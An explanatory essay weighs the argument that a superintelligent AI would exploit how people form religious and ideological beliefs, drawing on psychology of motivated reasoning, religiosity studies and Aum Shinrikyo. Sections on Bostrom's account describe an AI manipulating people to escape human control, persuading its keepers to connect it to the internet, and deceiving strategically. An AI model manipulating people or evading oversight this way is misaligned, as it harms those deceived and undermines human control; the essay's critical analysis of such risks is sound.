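# Would a superintelligent AI exploit the ways people come to hold religious and ideological beliefs?

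## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including social skills. Writers on its risks have asked what it could do with computers, weapons or money, and some have also asked what it could do just by talking to people.

One form of that worry begins with an ordinary observation. Many clever and well-educated people hold mistaken beliefs, some of them about God, history or the right way to run a society. Cleverness evidently does not keep such beliefs out. A mind much more capable than any human one might therefore work out how they get in, and use the same route to make people believe whatever suits it. Written out step by step, the argument has five premises:

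1. Intelligent people hold misguided beliefs, meaning beliefs that are false or that they hold far more firmly than their evidence warrants.
2. This shows that human belief formation has regular weaknesses, which intelligence does not remove.
3. A superintelligence would understand those weaknesses.
4. Understanding them would let it produce beliefs in people at will.
5. It would have a reason to do so.

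The conclusion is that a superintelligence would exploit the ways in which people come to hold religious and ideological beliefs.

### How the premises depend on one another

Premises 1 and 2 are about people, and psychologists and historians can already test them without any AI. Premises 3 and 4 are about capability, meaning what the system could do if it tried, although premise 4 also depends on how easily people's beliefs change. Premise 5 is about motive, which needs separate evidence because a system may be able to do something and never do it. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, makes the same division. It lays out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could end human civilisation, with one premise about the means such a system would have and others about its goals.

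The argument needs all of its premises to reach its conclusion. If intelligent people held no misguided beliefs, intelligence would be a protection, and a persuader could at most influence people who lack it. If intelligent people do hold such beliefs but their errors have no pattern (one man misread a chart, another had a bad teacher), a superintelligence has nothing general to learn from them. If there is a pattern but the system doesn't understand it, the system has no method to apply. Understanding the pattern may also not be enough to control what people believe, just as seismologists know a good deal about why earthquakes happen but can't stop them. And a system that could produce beliefs at will, but had no reason to, would leave people's beliefs unchanged.

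If either premise 4 or premise 5 is false, the conclusion is false too, because exploiting a weakness requires both the ability and a reason to do it. If one of the earlier premises is false, the conclusion loses this support but could still be true on other grounds. In an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein describe recommendation and advertising systems that learn across billions of interactions what holds people's attention, and so gradually shape what people believe. Such a system need not know that it is persuading anyone. This danger doesn't depend on premise 3, so it needs a different argument from one about a mind that understands its victims.

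Someone can also find every premise plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion, because the uncertainty accumulates with each premise. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 77 percent.

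Premise 5 draws on two theses from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage summarises in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still want many of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Brundage does not list changing people's beliefs among these means, so Premise 5 also needs the claim that persuading people is a good way to get those means.

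### Why premise 1 needs no verdict on any religion

We can accept Premise 1 without deciding which religions are false. Most Christians believe that Jesus was God in human form, Muslims believe that he was a prophet and not God, and atheists believe that there is no God. At most one of these views is right. Each has sincere and able adherents, so a great many sincere and able people are wrong, whichever view is right.

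When several views exclude one another, the share of people who are mistaken is at least the share who don't hold the most popular view. If able people divided 40, 35 and 25 percent among three such views, at least 60 percent would be mistaken, and more if the most popular view were false. A devout Muslim can accept this reasoning as easily as an atheist can, since each already thinks the other is mistaken.

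Ideologies mix factual claims with values. Two people who disagree about whether liberty matters more than equality may not be making a factual error. But communists and free-market liberals have also made opposite predictions about which kind of economy would produce more, and the same reasoning applies to those predictions. It also applies to beliefs about technology. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski has suggested in a talk that superintelligence is itself an idea that clever people fall for.

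Premise 2 does not follow from any of this, because a person can be reasonable and still be mistaken. Someone who grows up among honest people who all report the same thing has decent grounds for believing it, even if it is false. Widespread error is evidence of regular weaknesses only if we know how the errors came about.

### The terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do much worse than a person at many things, such as holding a conversation. A chess program on a phone easily beats its owner but cannot tell that she is upset. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead over people at chess, and also at noticing that someone is upset and knowing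 what to say.

Bostrom's later book defines superintelligence more loosely. Yorick Wilks (2019), in a lecture text for Gresham College, quotes the definition as covering intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The difference matters for premise 3. If the definition includes superhuman social skill, a superintelligence must understand people better than any human does, and the doubt is whether anyone can build one. Neither definition settles premise 4, because a system could be more persuasive than any human and still fail with most people, if the best human persuader also fails with most people.

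*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A doctor who shows a smoker an X-ray and talks him into quitting has persuaded him. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews research on persuasion by large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind today's chatbots. It adds the condition that the target can in principle resist, which separates persuasion from coercion, such as a mugger's threat with a knife.

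*Manipulation* is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can assess. An estate agent who invents a rival buyer to hurry a client is manipulating her.

A *cognitive vulnerability* is a regular feature of human belief formation that someone can use to make people believe something, whether or not it is true. Familiarity is one candidate. Jones and Bergen cite psychological research suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable. People who half believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains, but cannot remember where they learned it, have probably experienced this effect.

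### The line between rational and manipulative persuasion

The doctor and the estate agent are clear cases. For the cases in between, Jones and Bergen follow Susser and others in distinguishing rational persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence is open. Rational persuasion uses arguments that the listener can see and question, so he understands how and why his mind changed and can endorse the change. Manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in his decision-making. If he notices, he feels tricked and cannot make sense of his own motives.

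Jones and Bergen nonetheless think that in many cases there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, as when someone uses facts selectively. A campaign leaflet, for instance, might give ten true facts in favour of a new road and leave out the dozen against it. The reader can check each fact and judge it for herself, but she still ends up with a belief that the full set of facts might not support, and the campaign chose the facts to have that effect. This could count as rational persuasion because each statement is true and open to checking, or as manipulation because of how the facts were selected.

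The test of looking back also has a weakness. Ginis and Klein observe that when people's beliefs shift, they typically construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the shift at all. A thoroughly manipulated person may therefore endorse the new belief sincerely and pass the test. This makes religious and political converts hard to classify, because we would expect sincere endorsement both from someone who found good reasons and from someone who was skilfully manipulated.

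The usual definitions of lying and deceiving are also hard to apply to AI, because they refer to what the speaker believes and intends, and researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen define strategic deception by behaviour instead. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can produce true output when instructions or rewards favour it, but selectively produces deceptive output when those favour deception. Researchers can test for this without settling what, if anything, the system believes or intends.

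Some writers use "persuasion" only for changing minds by rational means. Jones and Bergen use it for manipulation too, partly because people and AI systems in experiments are likely to mix the two when told to change someone's opinion. We therefore can't tell from a measured change of opinion how much of it came from manipulation. This matters because the argument's conclusion is about exploiting people. A superintelligence that won people over with good, fairly chosen evidence would not be exploiting them, but one that said only true things and selected them as the leaflet's author did might be.

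### Can a mind have exploits?

Much writing on this subject borrows its vocabulary from computer security, where an exploit is a technique that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* predicts that AI systems will be used "to hack us". The forum post *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* takes the comparison further, describing the human brain as a jumble of improvised code running outside its intended environment. It claims that any mind that evolved naturally would probably have discoverable "zero days", which in computer security are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about.

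Ginis and Klein use the analogy too. Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Harvard, and Klein is involved in the governance of Wikimedia, Wikipedia's parent project. They start from Claude Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic had not yet released when they wrote. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ginis and Klein expect skill at persuasion to emerge in the same way. If they are right, premise 3 can hold without anyone making a special effort, because a system that gets better at language and reasoning in general also gets better at modelling people.

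But they also say the analogy breaks down because human thought, unlike software, has no intended function. A bank's login page is meant to admit only customers, so a stranger who gets in without a password has exploited it. When a sermon, a friend's tears or a table of statistics changes what someone believes, there is no design to compare the result with, so it is far less clear whether the change came from an exploit or from legitimate persuasion.

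Schneier's own examples depend on purpose in this way. In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023), he describes a developer who feeds an AI the world's tax codes and tells it to find the most profitable loopholes. He also describes an AI that accidentally finds a solution its designers never intended. The word "loophole" makes sense for a tax code because people wrote the code with a purpose. The forum post's phrase "intended environment" also implies a designer, but evolution has none.

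One reply is to use people's own aims as the standard. Most people want their beliefs about the world to be true, so a technique that works equally well for truths and falsehoods defeats one of their aims. The definition of a cognitive vulnerability rests on this idea and does not require the mind to have a designer. But the definition is broad enough to include a child's trust in her parents, since she will believe them whether or not they are right, and she learns most of what she knows that way. Removing trust in others from human thought would also remove most human knowledge, whereas a programmer can usually fix a flaw and leave the rest of the program working. People also want comfort and company from their beliefs, and a technique that provides these is harder to describe as an attack.

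Ginis's objection therefore applies to the word "weaknesses" in premise 2 and the word "exploit" in the conclusion. It does not affect premise 4, since a technique may change minds whatever it is called. Ginis and Klein also note that, in practice, an attack on software eventually becomes visible, while the target of an attack on beliefs may never notice, even in hindsight. Software also has owners who will pay to defend it, unlike human attention.

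### Bostrom's account and its restatements

The best-known source of the idea is chapter 6 of Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation, hacking and strategic planning. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, says the AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. An AI that was good enough at AI research could build this skill for itself, even if it started without it. Bostrom's standard example is a system on an isolated computer that persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet. The example does not involve religion, but elsewhere in the book he mentions that a technologically dominant power might use a brilliantly designed propaganda campaign to persuade whole populations to disarm.

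Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, whereas a superintelligence has only to outperform the best individual minds. A superpower in persuasion would have to outdo all churches, parties and advertising agencies combined. The reading-group summary also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer beside a human to a human beside a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant beside a mouse.

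Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a loose adaptation of the book for general readers, made the point more bluntly. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill, just as technical ability is, although people imagine AIs as nerds who are brilliant with technology and hopeless with people. He draws a comparison with historical demagogues and suggests that a superintelligence might understand the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with.

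Other writers make versions of the argument that don't require superintelligence. *Persuasion Tools*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes chatbots with millions of daily users. Their operators would first optimise them to keep people engaged, and could then retrain them to persuade people that certain governments are good or that certain ideologies are true. *Risks from AI persuasion* likewise describes persuasion as a natural and profitable use of AI models, and one that developers can easily train them for. In these versions the motive can come from a company or a government, so premise 5 no longer depends on what the AI itself would want.

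## Why do intelligent people hold mistaken beliefs?

Many intelligent people are mistaken about religion or politics, but premise 2 holds only if their errors come from regular features of human thinking and those features persist in people who reason well. Psychologists have tested both points, mostly by giving people of different ability the same evidence and comparing how they interpret it.

### Intelligence and rationality

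Intelligence tests leave out much of what most people mean by good thinking. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines rational thinking as having appropriate goals, acting sensibly given those goals, and holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. An intelligence test measures none of these directly. A woman who solves number puzzles in seconds may never have asked what would count against her theory of history, and her test score would not show this.

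The gap between intelligence and rational thinking is widest for myside bias, the tendency to seek, weigh and produce evidence in favour of what one already believes. In one of the older experiments that Stanovich and his co-authors review, people wrote down arguments on a controversial question. More intelligent people produced more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to how many they produced against their own side. In another set of experiments, where people criticised flawed studies, those with more verbal ability wrote better criticism but were just as biased against studies whose conclusions they disliked.

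Stanovich and West also ran an experiment whose participants could not easily guess that it was about bias. They told one group of Americans that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78 percent said yes. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and was asked whether Germany should ban it. This time 51 percent said yes. The gap between the two groups' answers was as large among people above the median in intelligence as among people below it.

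The subjects in most of this research were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range of ability can hide a relationship. But several of the correlations were zero, and if intelligence protected people strongly, some relationship should have shown up even among students.

Intelligence does help when people are told to put their opinions aside. If all things that are smoked are good for the health, and cigarettes are smoked, then it follows logically that cigarettes are good for the health, although the conclusion is absurd. More intelligent people are better at accepting this inference when they are told to judge only the logic. They can separate what they believe from what the evidence supports, but they often don't until someone asks them to, and few people are ever asked outside a courtroom.

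The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists several classic errors besides myside bias that are quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Another is the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die". Findings like these are the best support for Premise 2, because the errors are regular and intelligence does little to prevent them.

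### The same table, as skin cream and as gun control

A well-known experiment led by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), seemed to show that ability even increases political bias. The researchers first gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. Each person then saw a small table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. Some read that the study had tested a new cream for skin rashes, and others that it had compared cities that banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that did not.

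The table was designed to be difficult. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a similar example. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The right method is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84 percent of the cities without it (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. A reader who notices only that 223 is much larger than 75 or 107 can easily conclude instead that gun control increases crime.

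Kahan and colleagues chose numbers for which both shortcuts give the wrong answer. They also made a second version of each table by swapping the headings "got better" and "got worse" (or the equivalent for crime), which reverses the correct answer without changing any numbers. Some liberals and some conservatives therefore saw data showing that a gun ban reduced crime, while others in each group saw data showing that it increased crime.

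Overall, 59 percent of people got the answer wrong. When the question was about a skin cream, numeracy helped, politics made no difference, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth were right. When it was about a gun ban, politics mattered a great deal, and only 57 percent of that tenth were right. In a statistical model, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were more likely to get it right than people whose politics fitted the wrong one, by 25 percentage points among those of low numeracy and 45 points among those of high numeracy.

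In their explanation, a shortcut gives a quick but wrong answer. If a numerate person likes the answer, he stops there. If he doesn't, he looks harder, and because he is good with numbers he finds the mistake. He doesn't have to twist the numbers deliberately. Similarly, someone who checks a restaurant bill only when the total seems too high will catch overcharges but never undercharges, and the better he is at arithmetic, the more lopsided his record will be.

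Kahan and colleagues call the motive identity-protective cognition. Being wrong about gun control does an ordinary voter almost no harm, since his vote will not decide the law, but he may lose his friends if he disagrees with them about it. So it can make sense for him, though not for his country, to believe what they believe. Kahan and colleagues add that this happens on few subjects. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on such questions people with more scientific understanding generally form better beliefs.

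### The replications

The claim that numeracy magnifies bias was less secure than its fame suggested. The two gaps, 45 and 25 points, differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. Other researchers soon reported that they could not find the effect, though a guest post on Kahan's research blog, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one of these studies, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication.

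Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication, meaning they put their plan on record before collecting the data. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021) describe it as well powered (large enough to detect the effect) and report that it did not reproduce the numeracy finding. Three of them had also worked on the replication. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count the replication among the studies with mixed results.

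Kahan and Peters argued that replications might have failed because their samples were small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues responded by testing 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They kept the numbers from the original table and used five topics, including gun control, health care and immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. This gap was about the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics.

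On gun control, the original topic, people in the less numerate half were about 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with about 2 points for the more numerate half. The difference between the halves could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if skill made people more partisan.

So replications find the political bias, but mostly not the extra bias among numerate people. An earlier test, *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, had the same outcome. The effect of numeracy may still depend on the topic. Strömbäck and colleagues showed tables to about 1,200 people in Sweden, and found that numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. Time pressure did not change the bias on either topic. Their design is weaker than Kahan's, though,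 because each policy table had only one version, so its answer was unwelcome to only one political side.

These results fit with Stanovich's. Suppose less numerate people correctly read 40 percent of tables with welcome results and 30 percent of those with unwelcome results, while more numerate people correctly read 65 and 55 percent. The bias is 10 percentage points in both groups, but the more numerate group makes far fewer mistakes. Intelligence can reduce the number of false beliefs without reducing a bias, because bias is only one source of error. Premise 2 is therefore right that ability does not remove these weaknesses, but it does not follow that ability is useless.

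### Are clever people easier to fool?

In most research, more intelligent people hold somewhat fewer of the beliefs that critics call irrational. This is evidence against a stronger claim sometimes made alongside the argument, that intelligent people are more gullible because they are better at defending whatever they have come to believe.

The link between intelligence and belief has been studied longest for religion. Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall (2013), in *The Relation Between Intelligence and Religiosity*, combined 63 studies and found that more intelligent people were, on average, less religious. Zuckerman, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation*, repeated the analysis with 83 studies, partly because critics had challenged the first one. They found correlations from −0.20 to −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Dürlinger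 and Pietschnig (2022), in *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations*, found a similar result in 89 studies with about 200,000 participants and called the association small but robust.

A correlation of −0.2 between intelligence and religiosity is weak enough for many people to be both brilliant and devout. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 44 percent of the more intelligent half of the population would still be in the more religious half, compared with 56 percent of the less intelligent half. Zuckerman told PsyPost, in *Meta-analysis of 83 studies produces very strong evidence for a negative relationship*, that anyone who predicts a person's religiosity from their intelligence will often be wrong.

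The correlation also doesn't show that intelligence protects people from error, unless we assume that religion is an error. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* lists several possible causes of the correlation. More intelligent people may prefer analysis to intuition, have less need for the sense of control that religion can give, or conform less to the people around them. If conformity is the main cause, the correlation could reverse in a country where nearly everyone is an atheist, because believers would be the nonconformists there.

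Some researchers study thinking style instead of intelligence, using the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. The test measures whether someone stops to check an answer that feels right. Taking such a test might itself make people report less faith, so Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Atheists and Agnostics Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, asked about belief in a separate session. In four studies, people who did better on tests of analytic thinking were still less religious.

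Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether intelligence protects people from mistaken beliefs, since many of them are clearly false. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, a systematic review, reports that people with more skill in analytic or critical thinking tend to believe fewer of them. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* describes the correlations with cognitive reflection as weak to moderate. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* reports less consistent results when people rate their own thinking style instead of taking a test. Conspiracy theorists may well regard themselves as unusually analytical, which could explain the inconsistency.

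*The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* comes closest to measuring gullibility. Among its roughly 700 participants, more credulous people scored slightly lower on the reflection test (a correlation of −0.12). Both credulous and mistrustful people believed more conspiracy theories, but mistrust was not significantly related to reflection. The kind of careful thinking this test measures may therefore help people who believe too easily but do little for those who trust nobody.

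All this evidence is correlational, and education or upbringing could explain part of it, but it is enough to reject the idea that intelligent people are generally easier to fool. It still allows the more limited claim that intelligent people who already hold a belief, and have a reason to want it to be true, are about as likely as anyone else to treat evidence about it unfairly.

### Sound reasoning from different starting points

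People can also stay wrong while treating the evidence fairly. How much new evidence should change someone's mind depends on how likely they already thought the claim was (their prior) and how much they trust the source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, combines the two.

Imagine a follower of a religious leader who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is a fraud. A source tells him that the leader is a fraud. The follower thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or hostile. A reliable source is right 90 percent of the time, so it calls an honest leader a fraud in 10 percent of cases. A hostile source says "fraud" 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. The table shows what he should expect in 10,000 such situations.

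| Leader | Source | Number of cases | Cases in which the source says "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reliable | 250 | 225 |
| Fraud | Hostile | 250 | 225 |
| Honest | Reliable | 4,750 | 475 |
| Honest | Hostile | 4,750 | 4,275 |

The source says "fraud" in 5,200 of the cases. The leader is a fraud in 450 of them, so the follower should now think fraud about 9 percent likely. The source is reliable in only 700 of the 5,200, so the follower's trust in it should fall from 50 percent to about 13 percent. He has reasoned perfectly, yet the accusation has mainly lowered his opinion of the accuser. An outsider who began by thinking fraud 50 percent likely would make the same calculation and end at 64 percent.

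More accusers may not persuade the follower. If he judges each critic separately, starting with even odds that the critic is reliable or hostile, six accusations would raise his confidence that they are true from 5 percent to about 64 percent. But he may think of critics as a single camp, either all reliable or all hostile. Then even a hundred accusations would leave him below 10 percent, because a hostile camp would make that many even if they were false.

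If his leader is a fraud, this follower's error is in the probabilities he started with. He may have got them honestly, from parents and friends who believed the same thing. Greater intelligence would help him do the calculation, but it would not give him a different prior. He can only improve his prior with evidence from sources he already trusts.

Prior beliefs don't seem to fully explain the experimental results. In a study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 6 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer matched what they already believed about the topic. Politics still made a difference of about 8 points after the researchers allowed for this. The task was also just to say what the table showed, which is a matter of arithmetic. Someone can read a table correctly and still reject its conclusion because of everything else he knows.

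A prior can nonetheless make it reasonable to check some results more carefully than others. A doctor who sees a body temperature of 60°C on a chart will suspect the thermometer, and nobody would call her biased. But a partisan who double-checks only surprising results behaves in much the same way, though what surprises him depends on what his side believes. Strömbäck and colleagues cite work by Tappin and others in which people who scored higher on the reflection test updated their beliefs more nearly as an unbiased Bayesian would. If that finding is right, some of what looks like bias in intelligent people may be good reasoning from different information.

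This partly supports premise 2 and partly counts against it. The follower has no defect that intelligence has failed to remove, so his mistaken belief is not evidence of a flaw in his thinking. But someone could still exploit how he thinks. A leader, honest or not, can lower his followers' trust in every future critic by warning them that outsiders will lie about him. The followers' susceptibility to this fits the definition of a cognitive vulnerability. The resulting distrust also protects them against most strangers who want to change their minds, and a superintelligence that they had no reason to trust would be another stranger.

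### The scientists who joined Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that grew out of a yoga class in the 1980s, shows that people with scientific training can follow a group with extreme beliefs. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, claimed to be the first enlightened person since the Buddha and preached that the world would soon end and only his followers would survive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. In March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway. Police soon began investigating a group of elite scientists inside Aum, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Police Probe Focuses on Sect's In-House Corps of Elite Scientists* (1995). Police seized chemicals, bacterial cultures, and computer disks labelled with the name of Aum's "Science and Technology Ministry".

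The scientists had begun their work years before. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates the first biological weapons laboratories to 1990, and records that two members, Masami Tsuchiya and Seiichi Endō, made sarin in 1993. Chemists have to change their approach when a reaction fails, so these men must have been used to giving up ideas that did not work, but they did not apply that habit to their beliefs about Asahara.

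It is hard to find a formal argument that won over Aum's highly educated followers. In *Aum reflects Japanese society in miniature*, Ueshima says he thinks it was almost inevitable that so many followers were science graduates from elite universities, because people who reason well are quicker to see the limits of reason. He compares them to doctors, who learn the limits of medicine by seeing people suffer every day. This may describe how some of them felt, but thousands of other graduates had the same training and never joined. If good reasoning led people to groups like Aum, we would also expect belief to increase with ability, but the two are negatively correlated.

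Aum may have had graduates among its members mainly because it sought them out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the group looked for bright students and graduates, often from elite families, who wanted a more meaningful life. Unseen Japan likewise describes the elite as its main target. A group that recruits at good universities will end up with clever members even if clever people are harder to recruit than others.

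Former Aum members emphasize their desires more than their reasoning. Shin'ichi Hosoi, quoted in Unseen Japan, remembered hearing around 1979 of a prophecy, attributed to Nostradamus, that humanity would vanish in 1999. "This was happy news to me because I hated the world," he said. He thought the world unfair and believed that the weak would never be saved. Someone like him was already inclined to accept Aum's teaching about the end of the world. These are memories from after the disaster, though, and people who have left a group may misremember their motives.

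Experience could have helped persuade Aum's recruits where argument did not. Aum taught yoga and meditation at a time when many young Japanese were interested in mystical experience. Suppose a teacher tells a physics graduate that he will see lights after weeks of practice, and he does. He may treat this as a successful prediction, and it would be a fair test if only a true guru's pupils saw lights. But if long meditation and little sleep make anyone see lights, the result isn't evidence for the guru's other claims. The graduate's mistake is failing to consider this explanation, and a training in physics doesn't necessarily teach someone how meditation affects the brain.

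Belonging seems to have been the main reason people stayed. Members had to sign their estates over to the group, and from 1991 Asahara increasingly taught them to cut their ties with society. Leaving would then have meant losing their home and friends, and they had fewer outsiders left whose word they might have trusted. Some followers also seem to have stopped applying ordinary judgement to their orders. The journalist Shoko Egawa told The Japan Times (*Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says*, 2003) that Asahara acted on impulse, which made his followers' crimes astonishingly obvious. In 1989, one of the killers of the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto and his family left an Aum badge at the scene. Egawa thought this delayed the investigation because the evidence against Aum looked too obvious to be real.

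One man who left Aum credits his parents in *Aum Shinrikyo's power of persuasion* (DOAM, 2015), and says others were less lucky because they had no family to go back to. His father, Nagaoka, campaigned publicly against Aum, and its members nearly killed him with the nerve agent VX. The son has since helped more than 30 people to leave. A few years before the subway attack, he also tried to persuade Tsuchiya, the sarin chemist, to leave, but failed.

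## How do religious and ideological beliefs spread and last?

Aum seems to have won few of its recruits through argument. Researchers who study religion more generally have also looked for other causes. Some study how all human minds work, and others study who people spend time with. Premise 2 depends on such causes being regular.

### Noticing agents and remembering spirits

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people readily see agents, meaning beings that act on purpose, behind events. Suppose someone hears a rustle in the grass that might be a leopard. If ignoring a leopard is a thousand times as bad as running, it makes sense to run whenever the chance of a leopard is above one in a thousand. Anyone who follows this rule will have many false alarms, and on this view, belief in spirits and gods began with some of them.

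The classic evidence is a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Nearly every viewer described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid. But the viewers did not think the shapes were alive, so the experiment shows that people readily describe things as agents, not that they readily believe in them. The leopard part of the theory has less support, since Michiel van Elk and his colleagues did not find that people detected more agents when under threat. Most false alarms are also short, because people who mistake a cat for a burglar stop believing in the burglar once they see the cat. At best, this readiness explains why the idea of an invisible agent comes easily to people, but not why they keep believing it.

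The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argued that ideas best survive being passed from person to person when they break one or two of our ordinary expectations and keep the rest. A statue that hears prayers, for example, is otherwise a normal statue, so we can easily work out what to do with it, such as going up to it and speaking. A statue that hears prayers only on days that don't exist, and forgets them before anyone makes them, is harder to remember and use.

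Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues found that people who learned a list of mostly ordinary ideas, with a few slightly strange ones, forgot less of it over a week than people who learned other mixtures. They also found that the famous Brothers Grimm tales mostly had two or three counterintuitive events, while the number in the forgotten tales varied more.

The main objection is that people remember many things they don't believe, such as that Cinderella's pumpkin became a coach. Will Gervais and Joseph Henrich made the point with Zeus, whom people once worshipped and now only read about. The stories about him are as memorable as ever, so something other than their content must explain why people stopped worshipping him.

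### Sacrifice as evidence

Henrich, an anthropologist, proposed that whether a belief spreads and lasts also depends on what believers do. People can easily say things they don't believe, so a listener has reason to discount words alone. If a man says that the ice will hold and then walks out on it, he has shown that he at least believes it. Henrich uses the term "credibility-enhancing displays" for acts of sacrifice or risk that show a speaker believes what he says, such as a fast, a large gift or a martyr's death. Children who see adults give up food or money for a god therefore have better evidence of the adults' sincerity than children who only hear about the god. On this account, Zeus lost his worshippers when people stopped sacrificing to him.

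Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester asked Americans how often the people who raised them had acted on their religion, rather than just talked about it. Those who remembered more such acts were more likely to believe in God as adults. This is the best direct support for Henrich's idea, but it relies on memory, and believers may remember their parents' religious acts better than unbelievers do. Devout parents also differ from others in many ways besides what they do in front of their children.

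When someone takes a risk or makes a sacrifice for a belief, that is evidence that they are sincere, but only indirect evidence that the belief is true. A man who walks out onto ice has probably checked it first, whereas a man who gives his house to a guru may have checked nothing and simply been impressed by the sacrifices of people who joined before him. If everyone in a group relies on the others' sacrifices, it is possible that no one has ever checked the belief itself.

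Sacrifice may also help a group to last. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared American communes founded mainly in the nineteenth century and found that religious ones outlasted secular ones by a wide margin. He and Eric Bressler then studied 83 communes in more detail, counting the demands each made on its members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. Religious communes that demanded more tended to survive longer, but the number of demands made no difference in secular communes.

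One explanation is that costly rules keep out people who want the benefits of a commune without the work, but that should be as true of socialist communes as of religious ones like the Shakers'. Sosis argues that people resent an arbitrary rule unless they regard it as sacred, in which case they don't ask what it is for. The figures can't confirm this, because a commune with very committed members can impose harder rules and would have lasted longer anyway. A commune that lasts also has more time to add rules.

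### Conversion through friends

In the early 1960s, John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched a small American branch of the Unification Church try to recruit people around San Francisco. The Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon had founded the church in 1954, and his followers regard him as the Messiah. Lofland and Stark found that people who joined had usually become close to a member first. Many listened politely to the teaching but left without joining. Those who stayed mostly had friendships inside the group that had come to outweigh their friendships outside it.

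Their full model had seven steps, including a feeling of strain, a habit of looking for religious answers and a turning point such as losing a job. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips tested it on American converts to a Japanese Buddhist movement. They found little support for several of the steps, partly because converts reinterpret their earlier lives in light of the new belief, so nearly all remember having been troubled. They found much stronger support for the roles of friendship and frequent contact with members.

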